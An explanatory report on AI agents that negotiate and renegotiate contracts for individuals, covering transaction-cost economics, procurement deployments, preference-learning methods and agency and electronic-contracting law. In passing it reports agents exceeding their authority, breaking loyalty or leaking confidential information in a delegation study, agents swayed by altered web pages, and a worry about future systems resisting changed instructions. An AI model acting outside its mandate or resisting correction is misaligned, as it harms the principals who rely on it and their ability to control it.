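# AI agents that negotiate and keep updating contracts on a person's behalf

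## What a contract agent does, and the basics of contracts it relies on

An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. One proposed use is managing a person's contracts. The agent learns what the person wants, monitors the agreements they have signed, and negotiates changes with the other side when the terms no longer fit. The person it acts for is the principal, the other party to the contract is the counterparty, and the company that builds or runs the agent is the provider. The counterparty may also have an AI agent or may answer emails without one. Lawyers have long used "agent" for a person or company that can legally bind a principal. In most legal systems, software is not a legal agent, even when it does the same job.

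For example, a freelance translator might have a 12-month retainer with a client for 20 hours of work a month at $60 an hour. The client pays within 30 days, and either side can end the contract with 60 days' notice. The retainer pays $1,200 a month, or $14,400 over the year, which is a significant amount to her but too little for either side to pay a lawyer to revisit the terms.

Older kinds of software could do parts of this work for her. A drafting assistant can write an email asking for $66 an hour, but she has to send it, read the reply and ask for another draft. Chaboryk, Cartmell and Baker (2025), in *The (Speculative) Rise of AI Agents in Legal*, distinguish text-generating tools, which conventionally work in a single interaction and rely on the user to guide each step, from agents, which carry out a series of steps with little input. A trading bot with fixed rules acts alone, but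 only in the cases its programmer foresaw. A rule like "accept anything from $63 up" doesn't cover a client who offers the old rate and payment in ten days. A self-executing program on a blockchain, usually called a smart contract, carries out terms that the parties have already settled. It could release $1,200 each time the client confirms 20 hours of work, but it can't work out that $60 an hour has become the wrong rate.

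### The cycle

The agent's work is a cycle. It first learns the translator's preferences, such as how much a higher rate is worth to her compared with steadier hours or quicker payment. She then gives it a mandate, a recorded grant of authority with limits, an expiry date and rules for when it must ask her first. The agent then monitors her hours, invoices, going rates and the renewal date. When it finds a reason to reopen the terms, it negotiates with the client or the client's own agent. If the two sides agree, they make an amendment, a binding change to a contract already in force. Next comes performance, since she gains from a new rate only if her invoices use it. Finally, the agent reports back and uses her reaction, for example that it was too pushy or made the wrong trade-off, to update its record of her preferences for the next round.

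Companies and researchers have tried most of these steps, usually one or two at a time. Success at a single step doesn't necessarily carry over to running the whole cycle continuously for one private person. An agent that gets the translator a good price in one negotiation could still lose her the client by reopening the contract every month.

### Offers, amendments and gaps

A contract is an agreement that the law will enforce. Details vary by country, but a contract normally forms when one party makes an offer and the other accepts it. An offer is a proposal definite enough that a plain "yes" is all it takes to form a contract. "Twenty hours a month at $60, for a year" is an offer, but "we should work together more" is too vague to be one. Acceptance has to match the offer. If the client answers "yes, at $55", that is a counter-offer, which the translator can accept or refuse. The definition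 of an offer matters for software that can send dozens of messages a minute, because any of them might count as one.

An amendment needs the same two moves. Unless the contract lets one side change the rate alone, both have to agree, and the $60 rate stands until they do. The existing contract is therefore each party's fallback, meaning what that party gets if they don't reach a deal. A translator who asks for $66 and is refused keeps working at $60. But the fallback isn't entirely secure, because either side can respond to an unwelcome proposal by giving 60 days' notice to end the contract.

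Breach is failing to do what the contract requires. A client who pays on day 45 is in breach. The translator is also in breach if she stops after 12 hours one month because her agent recorded a reduction in hours that the client never accepted.

In practice every contract is also incomplete, meaning it lacks terms for some situations that may arise. The retainer has no terms for a month with 31 hours of work, an urgent job on a Sunday, or a client who starts sending machine-translated text to correct instead of documents to translate. The parties could add contingency clauses, which change their duties if a stated event occurs. For example, the rate could rise to $75 above 20 hours. But somebody has to think of each event beforehand, settle a price for it and be able to show later that it happened, which is mostly not worth the trouble for $14,400 a year.

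Writing the contract as code doesn't remove the difficulty. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) describes contracts ranging from a few scribbles on a napkin, through pages of legal prose, to agreements that a computer evaluates by running them. Code can settle what a term means in the cases the contract covers, but the contract still doesn't cover the Sunday job.

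### Why contracts go stale

The gaps get worse over time because the retainer records only what the two parties knew and wanted on the day they signed. Six months later, the translator's other clients may be paying $70 an hour, and this client may need 30 hours one month and five the next, but the contract still specifies 20 hours a month at $60 an hour.

Suppose she thinks she could get another $3 an hour for the remaining six months if she asked. That is worth $360, or six hours of paid work. Checking rates, writing the request and negotiating could easily take six hours, and the request might remind the client of the contract and lead them to end it. So she leaves the contract as it is, which is the right decision on those numbers.

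Large companies make the same calculation. Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, by Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, explains that hiring more human buyers to deal with these suppliers would have cost more than it brought in. Vertice (2026), which sells a negotiating agent for software purchases, says that one in seven software contracts renews automatically without oversight, and that three in four small ones renew unreviewed. Vertice has a commercial interest in making the problem look big, and its figures describe firms that employ people to do the buying. A freelancer has no such staff, so she probably doesn't review her contracts more often than they do.

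### The economic case

Economists call these expenses transaction costs. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist partly because employing people can be cheaper than negotiating a new contract for every task. The translator's retainer saves similar costs on a smaller scale by fixing a rate for a year, so the two sides don't have to haggle over each document.

In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues apply Coase's idea to AI agents. They describe transaction costs as the costs of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, which are the kinds of task an AI agent could potentially do at very low marginal cost. People would then bargain in situations where it had never been worth the effort. An agent could hold many negotiations at once and start them very early, such as in January 2026 for a rental in summer 2027, because it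 is limited by computing power rather than human patience. They also expect agents to help most in markets where firms profit from their customers' mistakes, and cite research on phone contracts, which many consumers choose badly given how much they expect to call. Wyse and colleagues sum up the hope as "highly efficient and bespoke agreements".

If reopening the retainer takes the translator only five minutes of reading, it makes sense for her to ask for even 50 cents more an hour, which comes to $60 over six months. But the client then has to answer. Shahidi and colleagues call this problem congestion. When AI lets people tailor job applications with very little effort, employers receive so many that they find it harder to pick the right candidate. The overall result can be worse even though each person's decision to use an agent is sensible.

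Shahidi and colleagues also warn that firms facing sharper customers may make their prices harder to compare. Price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, though many economists had expected easier search to eliminate them. An agent supplied by a platform may also steer its user towards whatever suits the platform. Nor does greater efficiency settle who collects the gains. As *The Agentic Economy* (2026) also argues, the same technology can spread benefits widely or concentrate them, depending on the institutions around it. Shahidi and colleagues call the net effect on welfare an empirical question and concede that the product "does not yet exist, at least in the form being imagined".

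Avoiding haggling is only one reason to fix a retainer's terms for a year. The translator also wants to know what she will earn in March. Easier bargaining doesn't help with that, and it may make her income less predictable if the client's agent can reopen the rate as easily as hers can. The argument that agents make bargaining easier seems to explain well why people would use them, but it gives much weaker support for predicting that those people will end up better off.

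### From research games to supplier deals

Research on negotiating software is older than today's language models. The Colored Trails game, a classic setting for this research, dates from 2004. In a recent version by Wyse and colleagues, two players cross a board of coloured squares, giving up a chip of the matching colour at each step. Neither player starts with all the colours, so they have to trade. Games like this let researchers study bargaining and deception under controlled conditions. Much of the later work on contracts between learning programs used a similarly simple setup, in which the form of the contract was fixed in advance and the programs bargained over a single number in it.

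Pactum, a company that dates its work to 2019, brought automated bargaining into ordinary business. Fortune (2021) described the method. A large company first answers questions from Pactum's human experts about the price, delivery, payment dates and quality guarantees it wants, the trade-offs it would make among them, and the limits it won't cross. A chatbot then negotiates with the suppliers. It asks about their preferences and looks for terms that give the large company the most value while leaving the supplier reasonably satisfied. Pactum's co-founder Martin Rand told WWD that the chatbot can also make several offers at once, all worth the same to the large company, so the supplier might choose longer payment terms or a different shipping schedule. This process covers preferences, limits and negotiation, though people handle the first two by hand. Pactum charged a six-figure sum for it,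 which makes sense for a company with thousands of contracts but not for a translator with one.

Walmart first tried the system on things it doesn't sell, such as shopping carts and fleet services. According to a Harvard Business Review article quoted by ProcureCon Supply Chain, a trade conference, the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers invited, against a target of 20%, and took 11 days on average. Walmart saved 1.5% on the spending it negotiated. That is modest, but Walmart would otherwise hardly have negotiated with these suppliers at all.

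Pactum's own figures are now much larger. In *Enterprise procurement, already autonomous*, the company claims more than 50 large customers with $55 billion of spending under management, and typical cost reductions of 1 to 7%. It credits Honeywell with over 2,500 autonomous negotiations and a 10% improvement in payment terms, and reports that 82% of suppliers in one Walmart campaign preferred its software to a human negotiator. Most of the available statements from users also come through Pactum. In a Pactum release (2026), for example, the head of procurement at SUEZ UK, a waste and water company, praised "significant efficiency gains" from a pilot. That pilot tested a tool that checks purchase requests before any negotiation starts, so it isn't evidence about bargaining.

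Observers with less at stake are less enthusiastic. A teaching case from the Thunderbird School of Global Management on the Walmart and Maersk pilots reports savings and higher supplier engagement, but also difficulty maintaining supplier relationships. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* adds that suppliers hoping to win new business often suspect that automated negotiations are just a way to put pressure on the current supplier. This suspicion is hard to reconcile with an 82% approval rate, unless most of the satisfied suppliers already had the contract.

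In 2023 Luminance, a London legal software company, demonstrated a contract negotiation with AI on both sides. Techopedia's *AI Contract Negotiation* reports that the company's Autopilot tool settled a confidentiality agreement between Luminance and its client ProSapient. Two systems went back and forth, replacing clauses that either side objected to, and finished in minutes. The account relies on Luminance's own claims, the other party was a customer, and confidentiality agreements are among the most routine contracts. Still, the demonstration showed that the exchange could run without a person relaying changes between the two systems.

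### Where things stand in late 2026

Companies now use AI agents to negotiate routine supplier terms. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart's system agrees on replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin items without human approval, while at Maersk a person approves the final deal. The practice is probably less common than the publicity suggests. Fairmarkit (2026), a vendor, reports that only 12% of procurement leaders have moved AI beyond pilots, but it gives no source for the number.

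Agents for private individuals are mostly at the trial stage. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) mentions FishBargain, which haggles for individual sellers on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu, and Project Deal, an experiment in which employees of the AI company Anthropic let its Claude models trade their belongings. Both concern one-off sales rather than contracts that run for months and might need changing halfway through.

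Anthropic seems to be still working out the rules for such agents. In October 2026 the Financial Times, citing two unnamed people, reported that the company was consulting law firms about how lawyers push a client's case while respecting a fair outcome. According to NDTV Profit's summary of the report, Anthropic wants "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests. It is weighing how often an agent should check with its user during a negotiation, how far the agent should trust the other side's agent, and how it can avoid growing ever more suspicious of it. Anthropic has also considered signed documents that set out the agent's instructions. The company declined to comment, so the report shows that it is asking these questions but reveals little about how it will answer them. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* concludes that until legislators act, the companies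 that build the agents set the agents' rules.

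## Learning what the principal wants

The translator's agent can't negotiate for her until it knows which trade-offs she would accept. She may not know herself. She would like more money and quicker payment, but she has probably never worked out how much of her hourly rate she would give up to be paid a month sooner. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent might buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller would have refused but didn't think to rule out.

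### Where the evidence comes from

The obvious first step is to interview the principal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* interviewed each participant and turned the answers into custom instructions for their agent. An interview brings out circumstances that a list of choices wouldn't contain, such as the translator's rent being due on the first of the month, or this client being her first and her wanting to stay on good terms. Interviews are much worse at quantities. If she says that quick payment matters to her, that doesn't show whether she would give up 5 cents or 50 cents of her hourly rate to be paid a day sooner.

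A principal could rank the contract terms, for example by putting the hourly rate first, then payment speed, then steady hours. A ranking is quick to make, but it doesn't show how much more one term matters than another. Read literally, this one would mean that one more cent an hour is better than any improvement in payment speed, which hardly anyone believes about their own work.

A principal's past choices can show how strongly she prefers one term to another, because she made them with real money at stake. If she once turned down $64 an hour from a client who pays after 90 days and took $60 from one who pays after 30, her agent can infer that being paid 60 days sooner was worth at least $4 an hour to her, if the offers were otherwise alike. A ranking of her priorities would not show this. But she could choose only among the offers she had. She may have signed her current retainer when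 she had no other offers, and old contracts seldom mention the offers she refused.

In a paired comparison, the agent makes up two contracts and asks the principal which is better. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025), a paper on negotiating contracts with many linked terms, separates such comparison queries from value queries, which ask for a number. Most people would find "this one or that one?" easier to answer than "what is 15-day payment worth to you?" But each answer carries little information, the choice is hypothetical, and the agent can ask only about terms it has thought of.

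Correcting the agent's drafts is almost no extra work for the translator, since she would do it anyway. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024), a writing assistant produced drafts, a user edited them, and the assistant tried to infer the preference behind the edits. The main measure was how much editing the user had to do over all the rounds. GPT-4 simulated the user, with preferences that the researchers had set, and a real person is likely to edit less consistently. If the translator deletes "I must insist" from a draft, she might dislike the phrase in general or only for this client. If she leaves the next draft unchanged, she may approve of it or may have been in a hurry.

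### Putting a number on an offer

To compare two offers that differ on several terms, the agent needs to turn each one into a single value. The simplest way is the additive value model, which multiplies a score for each term by a weight and adds up the results:

V(offer) = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + wₙ × sₙ

Here s is how good the offer is on one term, and w is how much that term matters to the principal. For the retainer, the rate can have a weight of 1 and a score in dollars an hour, so the total is also in dollars an hour. The score for payment can be the number of days before the current deadline, day 30, so payment after day 30 gets a negative score. The weight on payment is what each day's delay costs her, in dollars an hour.

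Suppose the client offers either $69 an hour paid in 60 days (offer A) or $66 an hour paid in 15 days (offer B). If each day of waiting costs the principal $0.10 an hour, then relative to payment in 30 days, A is worth 69 − (30 × 0.10) = $66 and B is worth 66 + (15 × 0.10) = $67.50, so the agent should take B. If each day costs her $0.05, A is worth $67.50 and B $66.75, so the agent should take A. The offers are equal at about 6.7 cents a day, and hardly anyone could say offhand whether their own figure is above or below that. If she works 20 hours a month, wrongly taking A in the first case costs her $30 a month, and wrongly taking B in the second costs her $15.

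The additive model also assumes that the value of one term doesn't depend on the others. Thirty hours of work in a month might be welcome if the client pays in 15 days and a strain on her finances if the client pays in 60. A designer can add a separate weight for each pair of terms, but ten terms make 45 pairs, and the agent would need evidence about all of them.

### Learning the weights from her choices

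People don't choose with perfect consistency, so an agent that learns from choices has to allow for mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model does this by making the better offer more likely, though never certain, to win:

P(she picks A over B) = exp(V(A)) / (exp(V(A)) + exp(V(B)))

Only the difference between the two values matters. If they are equal, the probability is one half. At 10 cents a day, A is worth $1.50 less than B, and the formula gives an 18% chance that she picks A anyway. At 5 cents, A is worth $0.75 more and the chance is 68%. (This counts a dollar an hour as one unit. A working system would also estimate how erratic she is and stretch or shrink the units to match.)

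The agent learns the weights by finding the values that maximize the product of the probabilities of all the choices she made. For example, if the agent initially considers 5 and 10 cents equally likely and she picks B, it should then assign a probability of about 72% to 10 cents.

### When another question is worth asking

She hired an agent to save time, so it can't keep asking until it is sure. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose a rule from decision theory. The agent first works out the value of the best action given what it currently believes. For each possible answer to a question, it then works out how its beliefs would change and what the best action would be worth. The value of the question is

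VoI(q) = Σ P(answer) × V(best action after that answer) − V(best action now)

and the agent asks only if this is more than the question costs the user in time and effort.

If the agent thinks her weight is equally likely to be 5 or 10 cents and doesn't ask, it should choose B, which is worth $67.13 on average against $66.75 for A. If a question would reveal her true weight, she would end up with an offer worth $67.50 in either case. The gain is about 37 cents an hour, or $45 over six months of the retainer, while two minutes of her time at $60 an hour cost $2. A hurried answer of "A" or "B", with the error rates above, is worth only about $14, but that is still enough to justify asking. If the agent is instead unsure whether the weight is 10 or 12 cents, B is better at either weight and the question is worth nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) makes the same point more generally, saying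 that an answer that changes no belief, permission or action has no value as information, although the question might still be worth asking out of politeness.

Dong and colleagues tested their rule with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. The flight task is the closest to contracts. The model was given a user's picks from five earlier rounds, could ask questions, and then had to predict the user's choice among three new flights, each described by eight features such as price and stops. Across all tasks, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The rule's weakness is that the language model supplies the probabilities, both of what the user wants and of how the user would answer. If the model starts out confident that the translator is a typical freelancer, it will calculate that it doesn't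 need to ask her.

Models also seem to ask too little when left to decide for themselves during a task. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 scenarios in which they could act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse. Every model asked less often when carrying out the task with tools than when only judging a proposed action. Equivalent wordings of the same question changed how often a model acted by up to 52.5 percentage points. So it is probably safer to calculate the value of asking a question in ordinary code than to tell a model to "ask when unsure".

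### How well models predict one person

The idea that a language model could stand in for a particular person got much of its support from one study. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to about 1,000 Americans for two hours each, then gave a model the transcripts and asked it to answer surveys as those people would. The paper's original version reported that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people did when they answered again. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built "digital twins" of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins were 72% accurate across 17 tasks, which was 88% of the accuracy people achieved when they answered again.

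Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave those twins a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and compared each person's answers with the twin's. They measured accuracy by how close the two answers were on the scale, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 would score 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers, 0.734 for a model with no personal information and 0.746 for a model with just 14 demographic facts. By this measure, using hundreds of a person's answers instead of those 14 facts improved accuracy by only 0.002.

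A model that gives everyone a middling answer can score well on average accuracy, because such an answer is rarely far off. Correlation is a better measure because it reflects whether people who answer higher than others also have twins that answer higher. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.20, against 0.145 for demographics alone. The personal data helped a little, but the twins still captured few of the differences between people. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with personality questionnaires. Most models stayed close to what people in general would answer, and GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits. An agent that stayed close to the average would give the translator an average freelancer's weights, which is no use to her if the average is 5 cents and hers is 10.

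Richer data and a newer model have made simulations better at predicting people's opinions. In a revised version of their study, run on Claude Opus 5.5, Park and colleagues matched 72.8% of people's survey answers using interviews and surveys together, compared with 60.4% using demographics. People matched their own answers from two weeks earlier 79.5% of the time. The simulations also agreed more with the person they were based on than with a generic person, the reverse of what Peng and colleagues had found. But the extra information didn't help predict how participants played five games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with interviews and surveys, 0.27 with demographics and 0.28 for guessing the group's average every time. Choosing a payment date seems closer to sharing money with a stranger than to giving an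 opinion about religion.

Ellis and Huang tested choices about money more directly. They had 267 American adults choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them. The participants later made 13 new choices themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 65% of the new choices with no information about the person, 71% from the written instructions, and 74% from the 13 earlier choices. With only two well-chosen earlier choices, it did as well as with the written instructions. A standard economic model of attitudes to risk, fitted to the 13 earlier choices with a choice rule of the Bradley-Terry type, predicted 75%, so the language model had no advantage over a method that needs little computing power.

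People were also poor judges of which method suited them. When the two methods differed in accuracy, 56% of participants chose the more accurate one to make their decisions, which isn't reliably better than chance. Part of the problem was how people wrote their instructions. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's choices, accuracy rose to 73%, about as good as using the choices themselves. Instructions written by GPT-5.4 did no better than those people wrote. This suggests having the translator answer a few comparisons and then check a description that the agent drafts from her answers. She might notice a mistake in the description that she would miss in a table of weights.

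An agent may know what its principal wants and still fail to act on it. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 models on 1,764 negotiation scenarios, such as refunds and deposits, in which a simulated principal tightened the agent's mandate partway through. A result counted as a faithful success only if the agent also stayed loyal, kept within its authority and protected confidential information. The models managed this in 6% to 75% of cases. Most earlier negotiation tests didn't let the principal intervene. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) points out that they represented the user only by a description written beforehand.

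Each of these experiments tests a single step of the cycle. None had an agent keep one person's preferences up to date while it renegotiated that person's contracts over months.

### Wishes that change, clash or don't exist yet

If people give a different survey answer a fifth of the time after two weeks, the agent will often see the translator contradict its record. She may have changed her mind or just been inconsistent, and the Bradley-Terry formula helps the agent tell which. Suppose the agent's record has her at 10 cents a day and she picks an offer like A. She would do that 18% of the time at 10 cents, so one such choice is weak evidence of a change. If she picks such offers three times in a row, and the choices are independent, the probability is about 0.6% at 10 cents but 31% at 5 cents. She may have built up savings and stopped worrying about late payment. The agent should ask her,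 and afterwards give the older choices less weight.

Learning what a person wants is harder when she wants two incompatible things. Suppose a translator tells her agent that she wants to keep Fridays free to translate a novel, but she accepts every urgent Friday job that comes in. An agent that learns from her choices will conclude that she likes urgent jobs and look for more. Ellis and Huang discuss this problem as present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes soonest, and note that the person's true preferences may be unclear. They also found that when an agent had both a person's instructions and her past choices, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. The provider's choice of model may therefore partly determine whether the translator gets her Fridays. It would be better to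 store her goals separately from her choices and show her when they conflict.

A client may also propose terms she has never thought about. Suppose the client offers $70 an hour in return for the right to train translation software on her work. Her value model has no weight for this, and a missing weight counts as zero in the additive formula, so the agent would score the clause as harmless and recommend the deal.

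If a language model judges a clause for itself, its own preferences decide the outcome. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) argues that nobody can specify preferences in advance for every unforeseen decision, and that a model can reason well and still have no stable preferences. If a model prefers quick payment to a higher rate, a higher rate to longer notice, and longer notice to quick payment, a counterparty could trade it through all three and back to where it started, collecting a small concession at each swap. The way the client presents the options might also affect the model's choice. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which altered web pages before shopping agents saw them, found that ratings, prices, the order of options and small nudges all swayed the agents' choices.

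### Instructions as an incomplete contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that gaps like these are normal when people instruct an AI. They start from the economics of hiring people. A complete contract would align a worker perfectly with the employer by specifying the worker's reward for every action in every situation. Nobody writes one, for the same reasons that the translator's retainer has gaps, and sometimes also because it is sensible to wait for better information. Designers face much the same obstacles when they specify an AI system's goal, so a mismatch between the stated goal and what people value is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models.

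Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot whose only reward is for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same contract walks around the vase, although the contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that the law and other people would hold the breakage against her, so in effect she reads an unwritten term into the agreement. They conclude that AI systems will need a similar ability to work out what a community would condemn.

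They also warn against rewarding only what is easy to measure. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores can push out teaching that the tests don't measure, so a weaker incentive may produce better results. If the translator judges her agent by the hourly rate alone, she should expect it to sacrifice the client's goodwill, which the rate doesn't measure.

The argument describes her situation well, but a language model isn't much like the box-carrying robot. It has been trained on an enormous amount of writing about how people treat each other's property, and would very likely steer around the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield distinguish a community's norms from an individual's preferences, and language models probably handle norms better. A model might know that freelancers generally object to giving away training rights without being asked. But norms don't determine whether a day's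 delay costs this freelancer 5 cents or 10, and the digital twin experiments suggest that the model will tend to assume the average.

AI agents also differ from human workers in the penalties they face. A worker who breaks the vase may lose money or her job, and may feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that such external penalties seem hard to transfer to an AI. The company behind the AI can still be penalised, however. Loyal Agents' *Agent Fiduciary Contract v0.2*, a model agreement between a user and a provider, requires the provider to ensure the agent flags ambiguities before it does anything irreversible. The user and provider share liability if ambiguous instructions lead to an unauthorised interpretation. The contract also makes the user responsible for "clear, unambiguous instructions", which nobody can fully provide if the 2018 argument is right.

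The translator also has an advantage over an employer, because a worker may want more pay before she agrees to new duties, while today's software generally accepts new instructions at no extra charge. (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do worry about future systems that resist such changes.) Leaving gaps is therefore cheaper with an AI agent than with a person, as long as the agent asks her when it reaches one. The models in Pochampally's tests followed explicit rules almost perfectly, so the translator could tell her agent to ask about any term that isn't in her record. That rule would catch the training clause even if she hadn't foreseen it, but it would also catch a new invoice address and every other small change the client makes. To be of much use, the rule needs an exception for things that don't matter to her, and she would have to explain what those are.

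## When an AI agent's acts bind the person

Suppose the translator's agent emails her client "we accept $50 an hour". Whether she has accepted $50 would normally depend on agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another. But agency law assumes that the one acting is a person, and her agent is a program. Courts still routinely enforce contracts made by software, including most purchases from a website, where no human on the seller's side looks at the order.

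### Actual and apparent authority

If she had hired a human representative instead, he would have actual authority to do whatever he reasonably believed she wanted, based on her words and conduct. If she had told him to take nothing below $60, he would have no actual authority to accept $50.

A human agent who accepts a rate below the minimum his client set might still bind her through apparent authority, which depends on what the other party reasonably believes. If she once wrote to the other party "he handles my rates" and never mentioned a minimum, they can reasonably treat his agreement as hers. The belief has to come from something she said or did, so a stranger who claims to represent her can't bind her, however convincing he is.

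If the representative has neither kind of authority, she isn't bound by the deal unless she ratifies it, which means learning what he did and then going along with it. If she doesn't ratify it, the client can usually claim compensation from the representative for acting as though he had authority.

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of US law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it. According to its commentary, a computer program can be neither a principal nor a legal agent. Programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and an unexpected malfunction has the same consequences for the user as that of any other tool. The Restatement isn't legislation, but American judges often follow it.

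Taken literally, this makes an AI agent riskier for the translator than a human representative. A tool has no authority to exceed, so the client would only have to show that the message accepting $50 came from the translator's software, not that the agent seemed to have permission to send it.

### The statutes on automated contracts

Every US state except New York, which has its own law, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that covers contracts made by software. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) explains that UETA calls such software an "electronic agent", defined as a program "used independently to initiate an action or respond to electronic records" without review by an individual. The term is misleading because an electronic agent isn't a legal agent. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract "even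 if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent can also form a contract with a human.

A contract is supposed to reflect what the parties intended, but a program has no intentions in the legal sense. Under UETA's official comments, the intention comes from "the programming and use of the machine", meaning the earlier intentions of the people who set it up. That works well for a vending machine, because whoever filled it with $2 drinks intended to sell them for $2.

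Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract can't be denied legal effect just because an electronic agent made it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't explain when an action is attributable, which is what the translator needs to know. UETA is a little more helpful, because its introductory note says that electronic agents programmed and used by people will bind the user. The note also says that UETA is "NOT a general contracting statute". UETA removes an objection to contracts made by software, but ordinary contract law still determines whether there was an offer, whether the reply matched it and what the terms mean.

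UETA also applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically. The agreement can be informal, so a client who has always discussed rates by email has probably agreed.

Article 12 of the 2005 UN Electronic Communications Convention sets a similar rule for contracts between businesses in different countries. A contract can be valid even if no human reviewed "each of the individual actions" of the automated systems or the resulting contract. The Convention was in force in only 18 countries when the UN adopted its newer model law in 2024. By September 2026, Singapore had joined, but the United States and the United Kingdom had not.

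### Agreeing to which terms?

These statutes make it hard for the translator to argue that a contract is void because software made it, but she may have a better argument about what the contract contains. *Contracting By Agent* (Patel, 2026) points out that a person buying online usually sees the terms, clicks and gets a confirmation within a few minutes, so a court knows where to look for the buyer's agreement. A person using an AI agent might give the instruction weeks before the agent picks a seller, and the terms might first appear on a page that only the agent visits.

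Suppose the client moves its freelancers to an online portal, and the translator's agent registers her there. The portal's terms require private arbitration for all disputes and let the client train translation software on her work. She told her agent to keep the retainer running smoothly, and she has never seen the portal. Did she agree to the training clause by giving that instruction, or did the agent agree for her when it clicked to accept the terms? Patel argues that the more discretion an agent has, the harder it is to treat its final click as the person's agreement to all the terms.

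Courts seldom strike out standard online terms, partly because the user could have read them. Patel thinks this defence is weaker when the user never visited the page, which would help someone claiming that the terms were unconscionable, meaning too unfair to enforce. He still expects judges to be reluctant to strike out the terms, since they are no more one-sided when an agent accepts them. The translator also chose not to visit the page. If using an agent were enough to escape standard terms, people would use agents for that purpose, so courts will probably want something more, such as a clause that no freelancer would expect.

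### The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting

The most detailed rules come from the UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts laws that countries can adopt in full, adapt or ignore. It adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, and UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide to each article. Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, argues that UNCITRAL's earlier texts don't deal adequately with the autonomy of AI. According to the guide, those texts were written for systems that a party programmed or ran itself, whereas people now rely on systems run by someone else and have little control over how they work.

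Article 1 covers any computer system that can act without a person having to review or intervene, including "non-deterministic" systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input. Language models usually work this way. Article 2 includes making, changing and ending contracts, so the model law would apply to an agent that amends the translator's retainer. Other laws, such as consumer protection law, take precedence over the model law.

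**Recognition.** Under article 5, nobody can deny a contract's validity "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed or intervened" in forming it. The same protection applies to single actions, such as an acceptance or a notice to end the retainer. Because of the word "sole", a contract can still fail for other reasons. The guide gives the example of a contract that requires a human to carry out a particular step. The client could therefore insist on a clause under which only the translator herself can agree to a new rate, and article 5 wouldn't override it.

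**Changing data.** Article 6 protects contracts written in computer code and contracts whose terms draw on changing data. The retainer could tie her rate to a published index of translation prices, so a 2% rise in the index would raise it from $60 to $61.20. The article also covers an agent that makes an offer because a market price has moved. A court could still refuse to enforce a term based on changing data if it were too vague or unfair.

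**Attribution.** Article 7 sets out whose act an automated action is. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding this, it governs. Otherwise the action is "attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide lists circumstances that may help identify that person, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from what it did. For an agent negotiating the retainer, these would nearly always identify the translator, even though the provider built the agent and runs it on its own servers. A surprising result doesn't change the attribution. The guide calls automated systems "tools with no independent will or legal personality".

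Attribution doesn't determine who pays, which the model law leaves to other rules. It also doesn't replace agency law. If one of the client's employees uses an AI agent to buy translations, the employee may be the user, and ordinary agency law then determines whether the employee's acts bind the company.

The guide starts from the principle that a party who uses an automated system bears the risk of what it produces. Under Article 8, however, the other party can't rely on an action if both the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If the agent offers the user's work for 50 cents an hour, the client should realise that something has gone wrong. At $50, the client might think the user just wants to keep the work.

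Article 8 is optional because some delegates thought existing law on mistakes was enough and that a special rule might interfere with it. Delegates also considered a rule on what a person "knows" or "intends" when software acts for her, but left the question to judges.

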